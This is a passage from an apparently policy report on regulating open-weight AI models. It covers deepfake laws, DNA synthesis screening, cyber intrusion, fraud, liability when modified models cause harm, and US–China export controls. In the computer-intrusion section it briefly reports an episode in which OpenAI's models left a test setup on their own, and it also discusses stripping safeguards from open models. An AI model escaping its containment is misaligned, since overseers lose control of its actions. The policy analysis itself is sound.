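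The Act passes the neutrality check, since neither the crime nor the removal duty depends on what software made the picture. It leaves three gaps that open image generators make worse. First, it punishes publication, so someone who makes forgeries with a downloaded model and keeps them commits no crime under it. Second, the duty to remove identical copies does little when someone can generate fifty different forgeries in an afternoon, because the victim may have to report each one. Third, people can fine-tune an image model on one woman's photographs and share the resulting file, which lets anyone who downloads it make new forgeries. The removal duty apparently does not apply to the file, because it is not an image. Congress could close this third gap by extending the duty to files adapted to produce intimate images of an identifiable person.

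There is some evidence of enforcement but little evidence that it has had an effect. In May the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites (Newsroom America, 2026). In September it was inviting complaints about platforms that had ignored the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Neither step shows that fewer images are circulating. Better measures would be how long platforms take to remove an image and how often it reappears. The FTC's chairman has told platforms they should give each removal request an identifying number, which would let the agency collect those figures.

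**Tools that make the images.** Minnesota has tried to act before the images are made, with a law against "nudification" technology, which alters a photograph to make a clothed person appear naked. A version that legislators considered in 2025 would have fined operators up to $500,000 for each unlawful "access, download, or use". The word "download" matters for open weights because the publisher of a general image generator cannot control what people do with it after they download it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for the apps or for Musk, considers the law hopelessly broad and probably unconstitutional.

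He contrasts it with an older Minnesota law against distributing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. The court applied strict scrutiny, under which a restriction on speech must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The law survived because it defined the images precisely, required intent and a lack of consent, applied only to private matters, and had seven exemptions, including journalism, medicine and research. A law on tools would be safer if it had the same limits and covered only software that someone designs, adapts or advertises for undressing people without their consent.

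Britain has moved closer to that approach. Since early 2026, it has been a crime under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, includes an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. This offence is useful for open-weight models because it applies to the altered copy and the person holding it. The developer of the original model has committed no offence, and police who find the altered file on a suspect's computer need not prove who published either version.

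### Pathogens and DNA orders

Even with a model's advice, someone who wants to build a virus from its published sequence needs genetic material, which laboratories usually order from a company or make on a benchtop synthesizer. Suppliers screen orders by comparing each one with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, checking who the customer is, and refusing or reporting suspicious orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the main chokepoint, where a digital sequence becomes physical.

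Synthetic DNA suppliers in the United States have screened orders voluntarily for about two decades. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its earlier framework with a national policy, NSTM-6. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must now buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from approved suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027.

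To be approved, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* identifies verification as the main change, because the old framework relied largely on suppliers' own declarations.

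The penalty falls on the buyer. A laboratory that breaks the rule can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university therefore has a strong reason to supervise its staff's orders, but a private company with no federal grants does not. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that work by such companies makes up a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States.

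Two tests indicate roughly how well screening works. NIST sent blinded sequences to the developers of screening software, and every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous ones, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. But in a 2024 test that Epstein and colleagues discuss, 36 of 38 suppliers failed when researchers ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The software evidently recognises the sequences on its list. The weakness lay in whether suppliers used it and how they responded when it flagged an order. Random test orders are therefore more useful to a regulator than certificates. Neither test measured whether screening has stopped an attack, and nobody can count the would-be attackers who gave up because of it.

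In January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would cover private buyers too. Anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis equipment to people in the United States would have to screen orders and customers under rules that the Commerce Department would have a year to write. Auditors would place test orders at random. The bill would also create a confidential way to compare orders across suppliers, so that a customer could not split a dangerous sequence among several of them.

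The bill needs three fixes. It caps damages at $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company but does not specify whether the cap applies to each unscreened order or to all of them combined. If it applies to all of them combined, the supplier in the example above would still profit slightly from cheating, although a court could also order the supplier to comply. The enforcement clause cites subparagraph (a)(5)(C) for the grace period, but that subparagraph does not exist; the grace period is in (B). The bill also would not cover an American supplier that sells only to foreign customers, a gap that NTI wants Congress to close.

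A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). Both bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them, and NTI is already aiming for a combined version early in the next Congress. Support is unusually broad. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in June in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and large suppliers want it because they compete with firms that avoid the expense of screening.

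### Computer intrusion

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a weak remedy for distillation, but it plainly covers breaking into computers. Someone who deliberately damages another person's system can receive up to ten years in prison for a first offence. The Act applies regardless of the intruder's tools, so it covers attacks that use K3.1 Pro.

Prosecuting a break-in can be difficult when an AI agent acts without instructions, because the prosecutor must generally prove that a person knowingly or intentionally broke in. In the Hugging Face episode, OpenAI's staff set up a test and the models left it on their own, which makes intent hard to prove. Congress could add a civil duty for anyone who runs an agent able to attack other systems to contain it, monitor it, and pay for the damage if it gets out. This duty would apply to people running downloaded copies as well as to developers of closed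 models.

Potential victims and software makers can often prevent an intrusion more cheaply than police can punish it. Since 2021 CISA has kept a list of flaws that criminals are known to exploit, which federal civilian agencies must fix by a deadline, typically within two or three weeks. The security company Bitsight found in 2024 that these agencies were considerably more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines, so the requirement seems to have some effect. But an attacker who can run an attempt for $42 will not wait two weeks, so the deadlines will probably need to be shorter.

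The European Union puts more of the duty on manufacturers. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours of learning of them. From December 2027, they must also supply security updates throughout a product's support period. This is sensible because one manufacturer can fix a flaw for a million customers at once.

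US rules on reporting cyberattacks are unsettled. A 2022 law gives critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, but they don't have to comply until CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing it. A separate law that protects companies when they share information about threats was due to expire in December 2026, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Reuters reported that the White House's AI task force met on 12 November to discuss how to get infrastructure operators to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences (*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026).

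Accounts of what the task force recommended conflict. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a Washington research centre's newsletter, describes at least 12 months of regulatory leniency for companies that voluntarily report flaws and incidents in good faith. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes leniency for AI companies whose models carry out attacks. Leniency for victims would encourage them to report, but leniency for the company whose model did the damage would remove a reason to contain it. A drafter could bar regulators from using the report as evidence without changing liability for the attack.

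### Fraud and impersonation

Federal law punishes any scheme to defraud people by phone or over the internet, including one that uses a cloned voice, with up to 20 years in prison. Since April 2024 an FTC rule has also forbidden impersonating a business or a government agency, which lets the commission seek civil penalties. In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on extending the rule to advertising systems that may help such scams spread, according to Newsroom America. The extension would shift some of the duty to the platforms that sell the advertisements, but in December the FTC was still only considering it.

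A 2024 case shows that penalties can work against phone companies that carry AI-generated calls. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice and telling them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. It fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million, but he said he would not pay. A state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and verify its callers more strictly. This settlement did not depend on which model had produced the voice.

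Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to delay suspicious payments and close accounts that collect stolen money. The trade body UK Finance counted fewer such frauds in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but the total stolen rose. Reimbursement helps victims even when it doesn't stop the criminal, though it may also make some customers less careful.

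### Who pays when a modified open model causes harm

Criminal law and regulation rarely compensate a victim. Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model, and someone else removes its safeguards, trains it on hacking techniques and uploads the result. A host offers the new version as a service. One of the host's customers uses it to shut down a clinic's computers, and a patient dies. The family could consider suing the developer, the person who modified the model, the host and the customer.

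| Defendant | Negligence | Product liability | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Hardly needed, since the harm was deliberate | Does not apply | Unknown, abroad or without money |
| Host | Did it ignore warnings or signs of abuse? | Possible, if the service counts as a product | May claim the immunity websites have for others' material |
| Modifier | Did it make a dangerous version without care for who would use it? | The best candidate, having created the defect | Often anonymous |
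| Developer | Did it publish without reasonable tests, when it could foresee the change? | Can blame the modification, unless it was foreseeable | Two strangers' decisions stand between it and the harm |

To prove negligence, the family must show that a defendant owed the patient reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby caused the death. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand held that a party is careless if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is how much the precaution would have reduced the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss.

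Suppose, using invented figures, that the harm would cost $20 million. The host could have spent $300,000 on monitoring that would have cut the probability of harm from 5% to 2%. That reduction was worth $600,000, so the host was careless. The developer could have spent $2 million on hardening the safeguards, but because people can undo such work, this would have cut the probability only from 5% to 4.5%. That reduction was worth $100,000, so the developer was not careless in skipping it. The family could reply that the developer should have kept the weights closed. A jury would then have to weigh everything the model's other users would have lost, and a trial about one death is badly suited to that.

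Strict product liability requires a defective product but not proof of carelessness. American courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable after readers ate poisonous mushrooms. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product claim proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, and the parties later settled. A weight file lies somewhere between the book and the app. Even if it is a product, these claims generally cover injury and property damage, so the clinic could not use one to recover lost income alone.

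The rule for dividing damages among defendants may matter more than any of this. Suppose a jury puts the loss at $3 million and assigns 70% of the blame to the user, 15% to the modifier, 10% to the host and 5% to the developer, but the user and the modifier cannot be found. The family would receive $450,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share, but could collect the full $3 million from the host or the developer in a state with full joint liability. Under full joint liability, a developer could have to pay for all the harm from a stranger's crime, and might reasonably stop publishing weights.

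The European Union has settled more of these points. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A university that publishes a small model would probably be exempt. Moonshot probably would not, because it publishes K3 partly to attract paying customers, and K3's restrictive licence also makes it doubtful that the model counts as open source. If a company builds exempt software into a commercial product, that company takes on the liability.

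### What a safe harbour for open developers would change

A safe harbour protects people who meet stated conditions from liability. Supporters reasonably argue for extending one to open developers, who give their weights away, earn little from each user, cannot monitor them, and may face a claim for every misuse. Closed developers can cover the same risk with subscription income. Without some protection, liability could drive out small publishers and leave the field to large companies and to foreign companies that American courts cannot reach.

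Protecting the developer moves the loss to somebody else. In the clinic example, the developer's immunity costs the family $150,000 if each defendant pays only its own share. Under full joint liability, the family loses nothing if the host can pay, but loses the whole $3 million if the host is bankrupt too. A legislature that wants a safe harbour should therefore decide at the same time whether victims will recover their losses from an insured host, from a compensation fund or not at all.

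The conditions determine whether the protection buys any safety. Publishing a description of the model, which is the sort of condition some federal proposals have favoured, is too cheap. Reasonable conditions would require the developer to have:

- tested the most dangerous version a capable attacker could make, and published the method and result;
- disclosed known dangers to hosts, with a contact for reports;
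- withdrawn its own copies and warned hosts promptly after a credible report of serious harm;
- neither advertised the model for a harmful use nor known of a planned one.

The protection should cover only the release of the weights. A developer that also runs the model for customers can see and prevent misuse as well as any other host, so it should have the same liability.

Export controls can also delay testing. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that under the deemed-export rule an American tester may need a licence to share certain pathogen information with a British colleague in California. Getting one can take a month or more, while developers want results in weeks. They propose a narrow exception for approved organisations, with staff screening, retained records, periodic audits and limits on the nationality of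 foreign experts. They also suggest that the same law's penalties could encourage developers to test models before release, because a developer whose public model gives controlled information to foreigners might itself be liable for an export. That incentive is weaker for open weights because the law excludes published material.

### Offenders whom penalties do not deter

The most serious objection to harm-specific rules is that many of them take effect only after the harm is done. Fines do not deter criminals whom nobody can identify, and prison sentences do little to deter those in countries that will not extradite them. An offender who has only $50,000 can lose no more money by causing $10 million of damage than by causing $50,000.

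Penalties are too weak a deterrent, even for rich companies, when the harm exceeds what they can pay. If a company worth $100 billion publishes a model that contributes to the $1 trillion pandemic in the earlier example, it can pay at most a tenth of the loss before going bankrupt, so it has only a tenth of the financial incentive it should have to prevent such a pandemic. Compulsory insurance would help with ordinary accidents, because insurers would inspect the developer's tests before setting a price. But no insurer could cover a pandemic, and penalties may not deter someone willing to start one, who may not expect to survive it.

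Defenders of the approach can reply that several of these rules act before anyone is hurt. A DNA supplier refuses an order, a phone company blocks a call, and a hospital fixes a security flaw. None of them needs to know who the attacker is or which model he used, and these measures work equally well if he is foreign, penniless or not using AI at all. This is a good answer to the claim that governments must either control the model or control nothing.

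It holds only where the controls apply, and an attacker needs only one supplier to fill the order. If ten suppliers each independently refuse a dangerous order 90% of the time, the chance that all ten refuse is about 35%, so an attacker who tries them all will probably succeed. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers. They expect the EU to adopt a binding rule in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue, while Britain's guidance is voluntary.

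Some gaps would remain even if every supplier complied. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that the new American policy covers only new benchtop machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. She adds that there are many ways to alter an organism without synthesising its DNA from scratch. The same report quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who doubts that NIST will have the money for its new duties. Screening lists also go out of date, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI tools make it easier to design sequences that a list-based screen will miss. Researchers have already found and helped repair one such weakness, but whoever finds the next one may not report it.

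No supplier can reliably block a cyberattack in the way a DNA supplier can refuse to make a dangerous sequence. A cloud company can check who rents its servers, but an attacker can use hijacked ones. That leaves repairing millions of vulnerable systems, whose owners may lack the staff or money to do it. Society already tolerates the harm from most intrusions, but an attack that disabled many hospitals or power stations at once would be far more serious.

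Governments can add further defences in case the existing ones fail. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat prevention as one part of a biological defence that also includes detecting an outbreak, tracing its source and responding to it. Gronvall similarly wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against a natural pandemic. These measures reduce deaths but start after the first infections. If tests showed that a model gave amateurs most of what they lacked to start an epidemic, using materials that nobody screens, there would be no company that a harm-specific rule could require to stop them in time. The decision to publish the weights would then be the last point at which a government could prevent the harm.

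## Checking the effects on other countries

A restriction in one country changes what developers, users and governments do elsewhere. An American ban on publishing open-weight models would make it easier for Chinese developers to win foreign users, and a Chinese ban would lead Indonesian or Kenyan ministries to look for another supplier. Any estimate of what a restriction would prevent has to include these responses.

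### Four possible responses

| Response abroad | Likely effect on the danger | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Users switch to another country's open models | Little change, or an increase if the replacement has weaker safeguards | Downloads and hosted traffic by country of origin |
| Developers publish from another country | Little change after a delay | Staff moves and transfers of intellectual property |
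| Other governments copy the restriction | A decrease, if their rules cover the same capabilities | Draft rules that cite foreign controls |
| Fewer developers publish capable weights | A decrease, at a cost to legitimate users | The gap between a model's hosted launch and its publication |

Users can respond to a restriction most quickly by switching to another model, and criminals have fewer reasons not to switch than businesses do. In a hypothetical case, a restriction removes a model with a million ordinary users and 100 criminal ones. If 600,000 of the ordinary users and 95 of the criminals move to an equally capable Chinese model, the restriction has stopped five criminals, taken an open model away from 400,000 people and given a Chinese developer 600,000 new users. The result is far better if no equally capable model exists abroad.

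Governments also switch between base models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national model projects built wholly or partly on models from France's Mistral, including Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM. Meta has judged one of its models "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, and if it continues to publish less, many other national projects may need a new base model. For now, the strongest candidates are Chinese. CFG, a European think tank, warns that adopting them uncritically would merely replace one dependency with another.

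Moving a developer to another country is harder, because the developer needs staff and chips there and the old government may object. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. After Meta agreed to buy it, China's commerce ministry began reviewing whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules.

In 2024, NTIA warned that American decisions about model weights could prompt some other countries to copy them by restricting open systems. That was only a forecast then, but it can now be tested against what has happened in China.

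### Beijing's draft controls

On 7 July 2026, a week after the US government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* says the talks covered closed and open-weight models, including some not yet released. CNAS notes that the options went as far as barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) says the discussion mirrored the American order of June.

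Beijing had good reasons to hesitate over export controls. The Jamestown Foundation explains that China cannot match American hardware and compensates by publishing models that developers around the world improve. Companies also warned regulators that controls would limit adoption of Chinese models abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

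The draft that followed on 16 October is much milder than a ban on publication. In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce and science ministries propose adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is either forbidden or restricted, meaning allowed only with a licence. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters. The draft would also restrict any model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and forbid the export of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category. It would forbid the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws.

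The treatment of a restricted model depends on how a company supplies it. The commerce ministry's spokesperson set out the differences in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| From weights already public | Outside the controls |
| From newly published weights | Automatic licence, more or less on declaration |
| Through a programming interface, website or app | Outside the controls |
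| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Installed on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installed locally abroad in other ways | Controlled; the company needs a licence |

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the threshold but already public. A successor of the same size would need a licence, which Moonshot would apparently get by declaring the release.

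CNAS's October commentary, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. The shift is only potential because the draft would let nearly every open release continue. But it would also give officials advance notice of releases, and they could later make the automatic licence discretionary.

Part of that procedure is already in force. From 16 October until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any listed technology. Public comments closed on 15 November. According to the announcement, companies register by supplying information about the exporter, the recipient, the technology and its use. But on 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas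 licensing rights", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). If that is true, registration may already work as a form of approval.

China copied its rivals to some extent. The ministry's spokesperson justified the draft partly by pointing out that all major economies control exports of such technologies. But the spokesperson also gave domestic reasons, chiefly the danger of malicious-code tools being used against critical infrastructure, so China might have acted anyway. The United States has meanwhile abandoned its own export category for weights, so China's draft is now stricter on paper than the US rules.

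Chinese developers have delayed or withheld weights, but there is little sign that the government made them. Z.ai ended its voluntary delay of GLM-5.3's weights while the draft was pending. Alibaba made an ordinary commercial decision to sell Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only as a hosted service. At a Shanghai conference in July, leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no official pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

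Tech Policy Press suggested that cyber threats to China might eventually push Beijing towards control. It also relayed the question of what would happen when a Chinese release became as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro reached roughly that level on the British test ranges, and officials did not prevent its release.

### What a downloaded copy gives a government

Most governments have no frontier developer to restrict. Open weights appeal to them mainly because they can keep a copy whatever happens to relations with the supplier. Sharma accepts that this control is real. But it covers only one layer of a larger system, and a government that has one release isn't entitled to the next. A ministry could still be running K3 in 2029, when criminals and neighbouring governments have much better models.

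To run an open-weight model, a country needs chips, data centres and engineers as well as the weights. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's most advanced chips could violate its export rules. The Malaysian government retracted the announcement within a day, under American pressure. The United States could threaten Malaysia's use of the chips even though nobody could have taken away DeepSeek's weights.

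Some of Malaysia's neighbours have spread the risk. Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, includes versions built on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Sharma regards this mix as a sophisticated hedge, but only while switching between models remains easy. She compares it with Ethiopia's telephone network, which the Chinese company ZTE built after a $1.5 billion loan offer in 2006. Subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia later had to split its next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power.

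AI dependence is still shallower than that. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on their chips the day it was released, but moving a Chinese model to American chips takes only days. A government can check how dependent it is by adapting a second country's model to one real task each year and recording the time and cost. If the cost rises every year, the second model is failing as a backup. To keep the cost low, the government should own its fine-tuning data and tests, because it can reuse them with a new base model, unlike the fine-tuned weights.

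The Chinese draft would make this harder. A foreign ministry could use a restricted model through a Chinese company's website without a licence, but the company would need one to install the same model in the ministry's own data centre. For models whose weights are not public, the easiest way to use them would therefore leave the company in control. The spokesperson also promised extra help with technology exports among members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, so access could come to depend on diplomatic ties.

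American supply is no more certain, since the short-lived rule of January 2025 also limited many countries' access to chips.

### Whether restraint hands the field to China

Opponents of American restrictions argue that users will adopt Chinese models rather than wait for safer ones. The commercial part of this argument is strong. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, adds that cheap models in factories and robots generate data that Chinese developers can use to improve later models. American penalties also don't change the incentives China gives its developers. Lawfare describes Chinese cities competing to subsidise developers, with Beijing offering computing vouchers.

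The opposing view is that nobody should publish models with certain capabilities, even if competitors do. Amodei's proposal to test every sufficiently capable model implies this for any model that fails. A virus made with an American model would be as deadly as one made with a Chinese model, and publishing the American model first would make the capability available sooner without stopping the Chinese release.

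The two arguments apply to different models, and much of the public disagreement comes from applying one of them to every model. Restricting a model that translates documents or answers hotel guests would sacrifice influence and reduce risk only slightly. But market share is a poor reason to publish a model that gives amateurs most of what they need to start an epidemic.

Models like K3.1 Pro fall in between, and the value of restraint for them depends on how defenders use the delay. Restraint might gain more time if foreign developers rely on American releases to catch up. According to Stanford HAI, many Chinese laboratories did so at first by building on Meta's open models. Now American companies build on Chinese models, so withholding an American base model would slow China much less than it would have in 2023.

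A variant of the first argument is that American open models would at least be safer than those from other countries. That could help ordinary users, who mostly keep the default settings, but it would not stop attackers, who will choose whichever model is easiest to misuse.

### Publicly backed American models

Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and warns that it will otherwise cede the global ecosystem to China. Sharma argues for open American models that come with affordable computing and financing, on terms that a foreign government could defend at home. She writes that American laboratories treat open models as a side project and that Washington's export programmes have mostly not been put into practice. Nvidia is the exception among the companies because it wants to sell chips, but its offer creates dependence on Nvidia.

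Public funding has been modest so far. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, to build open models for scientists. That is about $30 million a year, and a single large training run can cost more. Sharma estimates that Alibaba spends roughly $17 billion a year on infrastructure, though most of that has little to do with open models.

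A public programme could require developers to filter dangerous biology out of the training data and to let independent testers retrain the model before publication. A company competing for customers would resist conditions like these. The programme could also promise foreign governments compatible new versions for perhaps five years, a guarantee that a free download lacks. The promise would need an exception for versions that fail the tests, and foreign governments should know that when they sign.

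Such a programme would reduce the commercial cost of restricting dangerous models, since users would have alternatives, but it would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a dangerous model.

### What a US–China agreement would need

The Chinese draft uses parameter count as its trigger, while American bills use the number of training operations. The hypothetical training run described earlier used 400 billion parameters at a time. If that model had 1.5 trillion parameters in total, it would cross the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not the Chinese threshold. It would be better for an agreement to name a few capabilities and a shared way to test for them. Its thresholds would have to account for capabilities that are already public, so a cyber threshold below K3.1 Pro's level would be pointless. Biology looks like a better place to start because neither country gains from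 an epidemic.

Breaches would be easy to detect, because anyone could download and examine the file, but by then nobody could reverse them. Both governments would therefore have to forbid publication until testing was complete. Neither would readily give the other its developers' weights, so each could test its own developers' models with methods agreed in advance and let foreign testers repeat some of the work through hosted access, as British and American testers did with K3. Some biological tests would reveal dangerous information, so the two sides might have to share scores but withhold some questions.

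Mistral or a new developer elsewhere could publish what the Americans and Chinese had agreed to withhold. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making market access for all models depend on safety tests. If enough large economies did this, a developer like Moonshot, which earns money from companies that host its models, would have a strong reason to comply. That incentive would not apply to a developer that sells nothing, so its own government would have to act.

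A limit on open releases would do little harm to American companies, whose best models are already closed, but Chinese developers rely on publishing their models to win users. The Chinese government would therefore want something in return for agreeing to a limit. The US government could most obviously offer chip licences and hosting income, since it controls both. But more chips would help China train more powerful closed models, which is the outcome Amodei fears most.

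The 2026 talks produced no agreement to limit open releases. The incident channel agreed in September could help after an attack, but it does not limit what developers publish. In its October statement, China supported talks on the spread of AI and loss of control over it, but did not offer to withhold open releases.

As a smaller commitment, each government could use the new channel to tell the other 30 days before a developer on its territory publishes a model above an agreed test score. This would at least give defenders time to prepare. China's registration rule already requires its companies to report exports of listed technology in advance. The United States would need a new law, because its government learns of releases in advance only when developers choose to tell it.
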